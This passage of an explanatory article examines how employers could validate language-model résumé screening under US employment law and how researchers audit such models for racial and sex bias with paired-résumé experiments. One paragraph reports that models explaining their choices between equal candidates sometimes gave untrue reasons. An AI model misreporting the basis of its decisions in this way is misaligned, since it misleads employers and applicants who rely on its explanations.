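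All three measures depend on knowing how people turned out. After deployment, an employer can't know this for everyone because it never sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so Raghavan and Kim want the measurements made during development. They also want firms to document where their outcome data came from, since biased performance reviews would corrupt all three measures. They oppose giving legal immunity to a model that passes an audit.

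Their proposal assumes that the developer has outcome data, as the makers of earlier hiring software did. An employer that only writes a prompt for a language model usually has none. Unless it collects some, the ratio of selection rates is the only one of these measures it can calculate.

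## Proving that a language model's screening predicts job performance

When screening produces a large enough gap in selection rates, the employer has to justify the screening with evidence about the job. Courts have worked out what evidence is sufficient mostly in disputes over written exams and fitness tests. *Lanning v. SEPTA* concerned Philadelphia's transit authority, which required applicants to its police force to run a mile and a half in 12 minutes. Across the tests of 1991, 1993 and 1996, an average of almost 60 per cent of men passed, against 12 per cent of women. A federal appeals court held in 1999 that the authority had to show that its cut-off measured the minimum ability the job required. Three years later the authority won because it had data showing that people who passed the run had success rates of 70 to 90 per cent on physical standards drawn from police work, compared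 with 5 to 20 per cent for people who failed.

Other courts have been more lenient about cut-offs, but an employer that interviews only applicants a language model scores 85 or higher should expect to be asked why it chose 85. Under the Uniform Guidelines, evidence that justifies a pass mark may not justify ranking people by score, and recruiters often read a model's scores from the top down. Under the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026, much less evidence would be enough, but The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate-Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026) still advises employers to document how their criteria connect to performance.

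Few employers have much validation to document. Validation is technically complex and expensive, and Raghavan and Kim note that this gave employers strong incentives to avoid a finding of adverse impact, which would have required it.

### The kinds of proof

The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence. *Criterion validity* means that scores predict or correlate with important aspects of job performance, such as sales, error rates or how long people stay. *Content validity* means that the procedure is a representative sample of the job itself, like a typing test for a typist. *Construct validity* means that the procedure measures a characteristic, such as conscientiousness, that matters for doing the job well.

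Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, an employer can use content validity to support a selection procedure only to the extent that the procedure samples what the job involves. A language model's prompt usually contains the job posting, but that doesn't meet this standard, because an applicant who sends in a résumé has not done any of the work. The employer has a better argument if applicants for a customer-service job draft a reply to an angry customer and the model grades the drafts. That exercise resembles the job, though the employer still has to show that the model grades it properly. The Guidelines also rule out content validity as the main support for measures of traits such as judgement or leadership, so an employer whose prompt asks for "leadership potential" needs some other proof.

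Construct validity requires the employer to show both that the score measures the trait and that the trait matters in the job. The agencies warned in the Code of Federal Regulations that this is an "extensive and arduous effort" involving a series of studies, some of them criterion studies, so the employer still has to collect performance data. Language models make the link between score and trait hard to establish. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave models pairs of interview answers, one phrased confidently and one with hedges such as "I think", and asked for ratings from 1 to 5, with the top rating for an answer that demonstrates competency "accurately, consistently, independently". The models rated the hedged answers lower, so their competency scores partly measured how the answers were phrased.

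### The validity coefficient and range restriction

A criterion study usually reports a validity coefficient, which is the correlation between scores and performance. For people with scores $x_i$ and performance measures $y_i$, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum (x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum (x_i-\bar x)^2 \sum (y_i-\bar y)^2}}$$

A coefficient of 0 means that the scores have no linear relationship with performance, and 1 means that they predict it perfectly. With a coefficient of $r$, applicants who score one standard deviation above average will perform, on average, $r$ standard deviations above average. If an employer hires the top tenth of applicants by score, those hired will perform about 0.70 standard deviations better than the average applicant when the coefficient is 0.40, and about 0.18 better when it is 0.10.

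Even the best selection methods have correlations with job performance well below 1. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the correlation at about 0.42 for structured interviews and about 0.31 for cognitive ability tests. It would be unreasonable to expect a much higher correlation from a language model.

Employers can observe performance only among the people they hired. If they hired the high scorers, those people's scores lie close together, and the correlation among them is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Psychologists call this range restriction. Let $\rho$ be the correlation among all applicants, and let $u$ be the standard deviation of scores among those hired divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. An employer that hired strictly by score will observe

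$$r' = \frac{\rho u}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2+\rho^2u^2}}$$

Suppose $\rho$ is 0.40 and the scores follow a bell curve. An employer that hired the top half would find a coefficient of about 0.25 among its hires, and one that hired the top tenth would find about 0.18. Under the Guidelines, the result should generally be significant at the 5 per cent level. A coefficient of 0.18 would need around 120 hires to reach that level, but if people were hired regardless of score, the coefficient would be 0.40 and 25 hires would be enough.

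Statisticians can estimate $\rho$ by solving the formula for it. This is easier with screening software than with an interview panel, because the software can keep every rejected applicant's score. But the correction assumes that the relation between score and performance continues in a straight line below the cut-off, where the employer hired nobody. It also assumes that the score alone decided who got the job. If a recruiter overruled the model for a few low scorers with obvious talent, those people may do very well, and the correlation among hires could fall to zero even if the model predicts everyone else's performance reasonably well. Corrections can also be too large. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had over-corrected, and their estimate of 0.31 for cognitive ability tests replaced a widely cited 0.51.

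A cleaner design is for the employer to score every applicant with the model, hire without looking at the scores, and compare the scores of those hired with their job performance a year later. The other hiring method still narrows the range of scores somewhat, but the model's scores don't affect who is in the sample.

### What employers tend to have instead

After a year, the vendor may have replaced the underlying model, and someone will probably have edited the prompt. The Guidelines don't specify when an edited prompt becomes a new selection procedure, but the evidence favours caution. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs, with known patterns of required and preferred qualifications, and compared six formats for the judgement, including yes-or-no decisions, numerical scores and comparisons of two candidates. Numerical scores generally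 reflected a change in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did, and when a model compared two candidates, its choice depended on which résumé came first. An employer therefore can't assume that validity found with one format holds for another, even with the same model.

A new version's scores can closely resemble the old ones without predicting job performance equally well. Suppose the old scores had a validity of 0.30 and the new scores correlate 0.90 with them. The new version's validity could then be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69. The change will usually be far smaller, but someone has to check. This is easy if the employer has kept the original applications and the performance records, because it can run the new version on the old applications and compare the scores with how those employees performed.

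Some vendors offer the model's written reasons as evidence that its scores are job-related. But a paragraph praising an applicant's six years in intensive care doesn't show that this experience determined the score, or that nurses with higher scores do better work. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) read models' explanations for choosing between equally qualified candidates. Some explanations described the qualifications as equal and then gave an untrue reason for the choice, such as better formatting when the résumés were formatted similarly. Under the Guidelines, promotional literature and testimonials can't substitute for data, and a model's explanation of its own decision deserves no more weight than they do.

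A model's agreement with recruiters is some evidence that its screening predicts job performance, and it is far easier to collect than performance records. Castleman and colleagues object that recruiters also make invalid and biased decisions, so they are a poor baseline. A model can agree with them by copying their mistakes. In *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment research, Zhao and Wei (2026) likewise caution that a better result on a company's private records does not prove better hiring or better job performance.

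### The Eightfold study

The best-known comparison of language models on real applications comes from Eightfold, a company that sells hiring software. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compared nine language models with Eightfold's Match Score, so the researchers were testing their employer's product against its competitors.

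The study used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. Software removed names, locations and other personal details from the résumés. Each language model received a résumé, the job description and a prompt with six criteria, such as relevant experience and seniority, and returned a score. The study counted a candidate as successful if their application had reached a stage such as an on-site interview, an offer or a hire.

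The main measure of accuracy was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen successful candidate outscores a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50. For the adverse impact ratios, the study counted a candidate as selected if they scored at or above the model's median. The table gives the lowest ratio for any group.

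| Model | AUC | Sex | Race | Race and sex combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
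| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.62 |

Anzenberg and colleagues conclude that employers should not automate hiring with off-the-shelf language models unless they extensively mitigate bias, and that a purpose-built model can be more accurate and fairer.

The accuracy figures don't show how well the models predict job performance, because no one in the study measured it. If scores follow a bell curve and half the candidates succeed, an AUC of 0.77 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.46, and 0.85 to about 0.59. Both are higher than Sackett and colleagues' figure for structured interviews, and predicting job performance that well would be very surprising for software that only reads résumés. The models were probably predicting recruiters' judgments of the same résumés, which is much easier. Match Score also had an advantage over the language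 models, because Eightfold had trained it on earlier hiring data, while they got only a prompt. And if recruiters could see Match Score when they decided whom to interview, the score influenced the outcomes used to test it.

The adverse impact ratios also have problems. Because of ties at the median, GPT-4o selected about 68 per cent of candidates and Llama 4 Maverick about 54 per cent, so the table compares models with different selection rates. GPT-4o's lowest ratio was for Native American candidates, and 0.80 is within its margin of error of ±0.07. Its ratio for Black candidates was 0.86. The ratios also pool many jobs, and different groups may have applied for different jobs.

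Even so, nine models from five developers all had a combined ratio below 0.80, while Match Score's was at least 0.80 on the same applications. Since the models never saw a name, the gaps must come from what remained in the résumés or from who applied for which job. This result is a reason to investigate the language models further, but it doesn't establish that Match Score picks better workers.

### Independent tests

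Castleman and colleagues, at Princeton, built pairs of résumés in which one candidate was designed to be better, so they didn't need recruiters' judgements. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they generated a résumé that met exactly the required qualifications. Then they removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a weaker candidate, or added the same number of preferred qualifications to make a stronger one. They asked nine models to pick the better candidate or decline to choose.

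When the candidates differed by three qualifications, the strongest models were right 98 or 99 per cent of the time. When they differed by only one, Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87 or 93 per cent of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, GPT-5 in 83 or 90 per cent, and Llama 3.3 70B in 44 or 50 per cent. Most mistakes were refusals to choose, which do less harm if a person then reviews the pair. On anonymised real résumés from a Reddit forum, accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current models would probably do better still.

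Castleman and colleagues call this measure criterion validity, but it doesn't meet the Guidelines' definition because nobody in the study did a job. It tests whether a model applies the posting's requirements correctly. A model with a perfect score would also correctly apply an unlawful requirement, such as Duke Power's diploma requirement. The test is still useful for ruling models out, because a model that can't identify which of two nurses meets more of the listed requirements is unlikely to predict which will be the better nurse.

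Studies of AI interviews come somewhat closer to measuring job performance. *Better Together* (2025) used records of 4,372 candidates for 183 roles who had both an AI interview and a final interview with a person. The researchers trained one statistical model on ordinary facts about candidates and roles and another that also had the AI interview report, then compared how well each predicted the final interview result in the held-out half of the sample. That result is again a human interviewer's opinion. In a related experiment, they checked LinkedIn five months later and found that 41 per cent of shortlisted candidates had new jobs, compared with 23 per cent of those who had passed the AI interview, 21 per cent of those who had completed but failed it, and 16 per cent of those who had never completed it. They take completion as a sign of how keenly someone is looking for work. They had no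 data on retention or productivity.

Jabarian and Henkel ran the largest experiment that measured any outcome after hiring, which Zhao and Wei discuss in their review. They randomly assigned 67,056 applicants to interviews by a person, by an AI voice agent, or by whichever the applicant preferred. Applicants in the AI group were 17 per cent more likely to be in the job 30 days after starting, partly because more of them got offers. The experiment supports letting an AI ask the questions, but human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group and few performance records were available, so it provides little evidence about whether a model's scores predict who will be good at the work.

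### Less discriminatory alternatives

Even a solid validation study does not protect an employer that refuses a less discriminatory alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) describes such an alternative as a procedure the employer could find without undue hardship.

Suppose an employer compares two prompts using the application files of 200 men and 200 women it hired without using a model. It knows that half of each group turned out to be good at the job. Prompt A tells the model to favour unbroken work histories. Prompt B tells it to judge experience by the tasks people carried out.

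| | Men selected | of whom good | Women selected | of whom good | Ratio | Good workers among all selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 100 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 0.60 | 120 of 160 (75%) |
| Prompt B | 84 | 62 | 76 | 58 | 0.90 | 120 of 160 (75%) |

The prompts are equally accurate overall, but B produces much less disparity. Of the women selected using A, 83 per cent were good workers, compared with 70 per cent of the men. Women in effect had to meet a higher standard under A, which may explain its greater disparity.

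Computer scientists call the existence of many equally accurate models *model multiplicity*. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) uses this idea to argue that, unless a company already has the least discriminatory of the equally accurate models, a less discriminatory one exists and can almost certainly be found with some effort. Finding the *least* discriminatory one is much harder. The paper therefore argues that firms that build and use the models should have a duty to search for less discriminatory ones before anyone sues. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) agrees that accuracy and fairness need not conflict, and notes that several federal and state regulators had already told firms to search for less discriminatory models.

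However, the guarantee covers all possible models, and an employer who rewords a prompt tests only a small fraction of them. There may be no better prompt for the model the employer bought. If the employer tries 50 prompts on one data set and keeps the one with the best ratio, that ratio is also partly due to luck, and the employer needs to test the prompt on a second data set to find out how much.

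Finding an alternative used to be more difficult for plaintiffs. According to *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, the straightforward methods require the trained model, a large part of its training data, or both, and companies rarely hand these over. With a language model, a plaintiff can often rent the same model and then needs only the prompt and the applications from discovery. It is harder to prove that the alternative performs as well. If prompt B had found 117 good workers instead of 120, the two sides' experts could dispute whether the difference was real. The Office of Legal Counsel would resolve such doubts in the employer's favor, because it holds that an alternative whose effectiveness is reasonably debatable does not suggest an intent to discriminate.

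### Changing a procedure because of its results

An employer that finds a disparity and switches prompts has to consider *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which concerned promotion exams for New Haven firefighters. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and six of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white pass rate. The city would have filled its eight vacancies from the ten highest scorers, all of whom were white. The Supreme Court agreed that figures like these were enough to begin a disparate-impact case, but held that they did not give the city a strong basis for believing it would lose one. The exam was job-related, and the city had no good evidence of an equally valid alternative that it had refused to use.

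The majority in *Ricci v. DeStefano* said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity, whatever their race. Once people have taken the test under announced rules, they can legitimately expect the employer not to throw out the results because of race. An employer is therefore safer if it compares two prompts on old files before opening a vacancy. If it ranks this month's applicants, dislikes the racial make-up of the shortlist and rewords the prompt until the make-up improves, it has done something close to what New Haven did when it threw out its exam results. Lower courts have applied the reasoning of *Ricci* to sex as well.

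Scholars disagree about how far the case restricts debiasing, meaning changes to a model that reduce disparities between groups. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) treats it as a warning against correcting an algorithm after seeing its results, and as a reason to build in fairness from the start. *Race-Aware Algorithms* (Kim, 2022) argues that the law allows developers more freedom to debias. In Kim's view, every model reflects many choices and nobody is entitled to be judged by a version biased in their favour, so removing the bias need not disadvantage anyone because of race.

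The Office of Legal Counsel takes a much stricter view, that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That could cover a developer who picks prompt B for its ratio, even long before anyone applies. The same objection would apply to a developer who edits a model's internal representations to weaken its response to race. The office relies partly on Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to admissions at a selective Virginia high school. That refusal left in place a ruling in the school's favour.

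The stricter view is also hard to reconcile with the statute. Title VII makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, so Congress must have expected some employers to adopt one because it is less discriminatory. The office answers that a refusal matters only as evidence of a hidden motive. But an employer that accepts the alternative to avoid that inference has still changed its procedure because of the disparity.

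Outcome data would let the employer avoid much of this difficulty by providing a job-related reason to drop a prompt, which selection rates alone do not provide. In the two-prompt example, if the data showed that career gaps were a poor guide to performance and that prompt A was passing over capable people, the employer could drop prompt A for that reason. It could give the same explanation to rejected men and women.

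## How paired-résumé experiments are run on language models

In a paired-résumé experiment, the researcher changes only a signal of group membership, usually a name, and records whether the decision changes. This does not require the performance records used in a validation study or the real applicants used to compare selection rates. Social scientists developed the method to study human employers, and two of their American experiments now serve as benchmarks for language models.

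### The experiments on human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in Boston and Chicago. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and within each pair they randomly gave one a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The four résumés differed from one another, but random assignment made those with Black names and those with white names equally good on average.

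The names came from Massachusetts birth records of 1974 to 1979. The researchers asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, and dropped the names that many people did not recognise as Black or white.

Employers called back 9.65 per cent of the applicants with white names and 6.45 per cent of those with Black names, a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points. They called nobody for 83 per cent of the advertisements, favoured the white names for 8.4 per cent and favoured the Black names for 3.5 per cent.

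An employer who ignored names would have treated the two sets of résumés alike, whoever else had applied. Bertrand and Mullainathan considered one exception, an employer who wants a certain racial mix of interviewees and has an unusually large number of Black applicants. They thought this was unlikely to explain the gap, because the gap was much the same in occupations with very different applicants. It can't explain a gap in a language model's scores if the model scores each application without information about the others.

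For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 84,000 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. They sampled up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county, and sent each vacancy up to eight applications, in pairs of one Black and one white name. Within 30 days the companies had contacted 25.1 per cent of the applicants with white names and 23.0 per cent of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points.

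The adverse impact ratio is 0.67 in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment and 0.92 in Kline and colleagues'. The four-fifths rule would flag the 2001 employers in the first and clear the large companies in the second, even though chance does not credibly explain the callback gap in either. Much of the difference between the ratios comes from the overall callback rate. If the large companies had called back only 9.65 per cent of white applicants, the same 2.1-point gap would have given a ratio of 0.78.

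Kline and colleagues also found that discrimination varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most by race accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Companies contacted men and women equally often on average, but only because some favoured men and others favoured women. The standard deviation of the gender gap across companies was 2.7 percentage points, larger than the average racial gap.

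### Running the experiment on a model

A language model called through a programming interface normally keeps no memory of earlier calls, so a researcher can submit exactly the same résumé under two names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the design of Kline and colleagues in this way to test 14 models. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested eight models on applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district.

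The researcher first needs base résumés, either invented or real. Gao and colleagues invented education and work histories to suit 6,006 real job postings and made four pairs for each posting, for a total of 24,024. Gaebler and colleagues started from 801 real applications, each with a résumé and a transcript of interview answers, and made eight versions of each to cover four racial groups and two sexes. Real applications are closer to what an employer receives, but they contain other clues to race or sex, such as a women's college or a mention of a husband. Gaebler and colleagues removed the clues they could find and assigned each synthetic applicant one of three Texas universities at random.

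A language model can also write the résumés, which is cheaper but riskier. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), mostly employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, warn in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that a model asked to rewrite a résumé for another group may also change how qualified the person seems. They therefore generate a neutral résumé first and add the group signal in a separate step. They also recommend scoring the résumés with a model from a different family, in case a model gives higher scores to its own style of writing. If the signal is only a name, ordinary software can replace it without changing any other word.

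Researchers then choose the names. Gao and colleagues reused the lists from the human experiments. Gaebler and colleagues drew 100,000 names from North Carolina's voter file and fitted a statistical model to find 20 full names that strongly signalled each combination of race and sex. A longer list is safer because a result based on four names may reflect something particular to those names rather than race or sex.

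The researcher should then check that the model can identify the intended group from the application. Gaebler and colleagues gave each model the finished applications and asked for the applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended group more than 90 per cent of the time in most cases, and the exceptions came mainly from weaker models that gave nonsensical answers or declined to answer. This check belongs in a separate call, since a question about race in the screening prompt could alter the decision. A gap of zero means very little if the model fails the check. Even a model that can identify the group when asked may ignore that information when it screens.

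Prompts differ between studies. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was a hiring manager deciding whether to advance a candidate to a phone screen, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no. They supplied the employer's name, the job title, the location and the posting date, but no description of the work. Gaebler and colleagues supplied the job requirements and asked for a written summary and three partial ratings before an overall recommendation from 1 to 5. They also reworded their prompt by having a model translate it into another language and back. They tested the rewording on one model, and the gaps changed only slightly more than chance would explain. An auditor of a commercial product should use the vendor's own prompt, because the result might depend on it.

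Decoding settings control how the model turns probabilities into words. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable next word, while at temperature 1 it picks at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the probability of "yes" is 0.70 under one name and 0.55 under the other. At temperature 0 the model accepts both applicants and the experiment shows no gap, while at temperature 1 it accepts them 70 and 55 per cent of the time. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, temperature 0 turns a trivial difference into opposite decisions. Gao and colleagues used temperature 0 and, for some of the newer models, also switched off the reasoning before the answer, which an employer might well leave on.

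Finally, the researcher's software has to extract a decision from each reply. Gao and colleagues took the first "yes" or "no" and excluded replies that contained neither. Researchers who exclude replies should report the exclusions by group, because a model that more often fails to answer about Black applicants is treating them differently. For software that ranks applicants, Yashwant and colleagues measure how far the altered résumé moves in the ranking and whether it drops off the shortlist. An applicant who falls from third to ninth place loses an interview if the employer interviews five people, but not if it interviews 20.

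### Analysing matched pairs

Suppose a researcher submits 1,000 résumés, each once under a name from group A and once under a name from group B, with these results:

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 490 | 30 |
| A rejected | 10 | 470 |

The model accepts 520 of the A versions and 500 of the B versions. The callback gap is 2 percentage points, and the adverse impact ratio is 500/520, or 0.96.

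In 960 of the pairs both versions received the same decision, so these pairs give no sign of which group the model favours. The evidence is in the 40 discordant pairs. If the model favoured neither group, each discordant pair would be as likely to go to A as to B, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. Let $b$ be the number of pairs in which only A was accepted and $c$ the number in which only B was. Then

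$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-10-1)^2}{40} \approx 9.0$$

A model that favoured neither group would produce a value this large only about three times in a thousand (p ≈ 0.003).

An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the results as 2,000 separate applicants would use a two-proportion z-test and get a z of about 0.9, which is far from significant. That test allows for the chance that one group has better résumés, which can't happen here because both groups have the same résumés. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap is 0.8 to 3.2 points with the pairing and −2.4 to 6.4 points without it.

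Many decisions can also depend on the name even when the gap is small. Suppose another model accepts only A in 210 pairs and only B in 190. The gap is again 2 points, but McNemar's statistic is 0.9, which is not good evidence that the model favours A. Yet changing the name changed the outcome for 40 per cent of the résumés, which is a separate reason for alarm. Among the newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, the number of discordant pairs ranged from 547 to 3,643 out of 24,024.

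As a control, the researcher can replace one white name with another and count how many decisions change. If replacing Emily with Anne changes as many decisions as replacing Emily with Lakisha, the model is probably reacting to small changes in the text, and race may have little to do with it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Researchers can cheaply run each pair many times, but they should not count every run as a separate observation. In the example above, ten runs with identical results would give 300 discordant pairs favouring A and 100 favouring B, and McNemar's statistic would rise from 9 to 99, although the researcher would have learned nothing new from the same 1,000 résumés. Repeated calls are useful at higher temperatures for estimating how often the model accepts a given résumé. The researcher should then average the runs for each résumé and count each average once.

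A similar error arises when many pairs share a résumé or a job posting. A model's reaction to a name may depend on the job, so four pairs for the same posting carry less information than four pairs for different ones. If each cluster contains $m$ pairs, and the differences within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the estimated gap is larger by a factor of about

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

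With four pairs per posting and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is only 1.3. But if a researcher puts 200 pairs of names into each of 50 résumés, the same correlation gives a factor of 20.9, and the 10,000 pairs carry about as much information as 480 independent ones.

Gao and colleagues dealt with this by resampling whole postings. They drew 6,006 postings at random with replacement, recalculated the gap, and repeated this 2,000 times to see how much the gap varied. The correction barely changed their conclusions. Gaebler and colleagues grouped their results by the real application behind each synthetic one. Résumés also cluster by name, so Bertrand and Mullainathan checked that their result remained significant when they allowed for correlation among résumés with the same first name.

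Testing many models or groups makes false alarms more likely. If 14 models had no gap at all and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be about one in two. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, so with 14 models a gap counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0036. Two of the racial gaps that Gao and colleagues found were no longer significant after this correction. Yashwant and colleagues calculated nine measures for each of ten versions of their résumés, or 90 results, and used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg correction. One of their borderline results was for the neutral version, which carried no group signal, so an auditor should hesitate to attribute a similar result for another version to bias.

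### Asking the model to choose between two applicants

Some experiments show the model both résumés together and ask which candidate is better. This can greatly exaggerate a small preference. Suppose a model would score a résumé 80.1 under one name and 80.0 under the other. If the résumés were scored separately, both applicants would fall on the same side of almost any cut-off. In a forced choice, the same name might win every time, because the résumés differ only in the name.

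A forced choice therefore measures how the model breaks ties. This matters if an employer uses the model to compare near-equal finalists, but the winning percentage isn't a callback gap, so it can't be compared with the 2.1-point gap in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. Letting the model declare a tie, as Castleman and colleagues did in their tests of validity, makes the comparison less artificial.

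The order of the résumés can also affect forced choices, as Roy and colleagues found when they asked models to compare two résumés. If a model picks the first candidate 70 per cent of the time regardless of name, and the researcher always lists the white name first, white names will win 70 per cent of the comparisons. Presenting every pair in both orders removes this error from the average and reveals how often the model picks the same person both times. When that is rare, the model's choices are weak evidence of how it rates either candidate.

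### What else a name signals

A name chosen to signal race or sex may also suggest class, age or religion. Among girls with the names used in Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, 92 per cent of the white girls' mothers had finished high school, compared with 61 per cent of the Black girls' mothers, so employers might have been reacting to class.

To test whether employers were responding to class, Bertrand and Mullainathan compared names within each combination of race and sex. If class mattered, Black applicants called Kenya or Jamal should have received more callbacks than those called Latonya or Leroy, because mothers who chose the first two names had more education on average. Instead, in all four groups, the names with better-educated mothers tended to receive slightly fewer callbacks, though none of the correlations was statistically significant. This is a weak test, with only about nine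 names in each group, but Kline and colleagues used more names and also found no clear differences between first names of the same race and sex.

Religion is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the gap. In the 2004 study, Aisha had the lowest callback rate among the Black women's names, at 2.2 per cent, and Rasheed had the lowest among the Black men's names, at 3.0 per cent. Both names may suggest that the applicant is Muslim, but the numbers are too small to show whether religion affected the callbacks. Title VII prohibits discrimination by religion but not by social class, so a gap caused by religion would still be a legal problem, although the researcher would have misreported it as racial discrimination.

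Reusing the old name lists can make an applicant seem the wrong age. People born between 1974 and 1979 are now around 50, so a name typical of those years looks a little odd on a recent graduate's résumé. In a comparison of Black and white names, this effect should largely cancel out if both lists come from the same years, but it will not if one list is older.

A researcher can do far more about these problems with a language model than Bertrand and Mullainathan could. Testing hundreds of names takes little more work than testing nine. The researcher can also ask the model, in separate calls, to guess the class, age and religion of a person with each name, and then compare Black and white names that produce similar guesses.

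### The Heckman–Siegelman critique

In 1993 the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised a more technical objection to paired experiments. It applies even if the applicants are equally qualified on paper and employers believe the two groups are equally good on average. Heckman concluded in *Detecting Discrimination* (1998) that such experiments can find discrimination where there is none and hide it where it exists.

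The objection concerns qualities that a résumé leaves out, such as reliability. Suppose employers believe that these qualities vary more among Black applicants than among white ones. An employer calls an applicant with a weak résumé only on the chance that the hidden qualities are excellent, which the employer would think more likely if the applicant is Black. When the résumé is strong, the employer worries only that the hidden qualities are terrible, and would think that more likely for a Black applicant too.

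Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, writes this as a formula. Let $X$ be the quality of the résumé, $\beta$ the weight that employers give it, and $c$ the standard that an applicant must meet. $R$ is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and $\gamma$ is the amount by which employers mark Black applicants up or down. $\sigma_R$ is the spread of hidden qualities in the applicant's group, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Then

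$$P(\text{callback}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\beta X + \gamma R - c}{\sigma_R}\right)$$

Let $\gamma$ be zero, so that employers don't mark anyone down, and let the spread be 1 for white applicants and 1.25 for Black applicants. If the résumés are one unit below the standard, employers call 21 per cent of Black applicants and 16 per cent of white ones. If the résumés are one unit above it, employers call 79 per cent of Black applicants and 84 per cent of white ones. So the apparent direction of discrimination depends on how good the researcher made the résumés.

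Neumark's correction requires résumés of varying quality. If hidden qualities vary more in one group, a better résumé will raise that group's callback rate by less. The correction assumes that employers value a given qualification equally in both groups, which is false if, for example, they discount a Black applicant's degree out of prejudice. Under this assumption, the difference in how callbacks respond to résumé quality gives the ratio of the two groups' spreads in hidden qualities, and a statistical model can separate $\gamma$ from the effect of the spreads. Researchers can partly test the assumption by varying several qualifications, because each should imply the same ratio.

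Bertrand and Mullainathan used stronger and weaker résumés, so Neumark could apply the correction to their data. Stronger résumés raised callbacks from 8.5 to 10.8 per cent for white names but only from 6.2 to 6.7 per cent for Black names. In Neumark's main estimates, marking Black applicants down accounted for a gap of 5 to 9 percentage points, larger than the original gap of 3. These estimates are imprecise, and the difference in spread was not statistically significant, but they do not support the idea that the original finding was spurious.

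Other experiments produced less robust results. Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, reanalysed ten studies with suitable data. Just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign, while the housing estimates were robust.

Most of this difficulty disappears with a language model. Neumark notes that employers' decisions should not vary at random if they see only identical files, and he has to explain the variation by differences between firms or errors in their guesses. A researcher who tests one model at temperature zero has no such variation to explain and knows every word that went into each decision. If the answer changes when only the name differs, the researcher can attribute the change to the name.

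The dependence on résumé quality does carry over to language models. A model might respond less to good qualifications under a Black name, as human employers did in 2001, so the gap at one level of quality would not reliably predict the gap at another. Researchers can run résumés from very weak to very strong and report the gap at each level, without Neumark's assumptions about bell curves and equal weights. The gap that matters to an employer is the one among its own applicants, especially those near the cut-off.

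Neumark argues that treating groups differently because of beliefs about their variability is an artefact of the experiment, and that legal writers, to his knowledge, do not regard it as discrimination. But an employer who rejects Lakisha and interviews Emily because Black applicants seem riskier has still made the decision by race, so this argument would be a poor defence.

### Whether race can be switched

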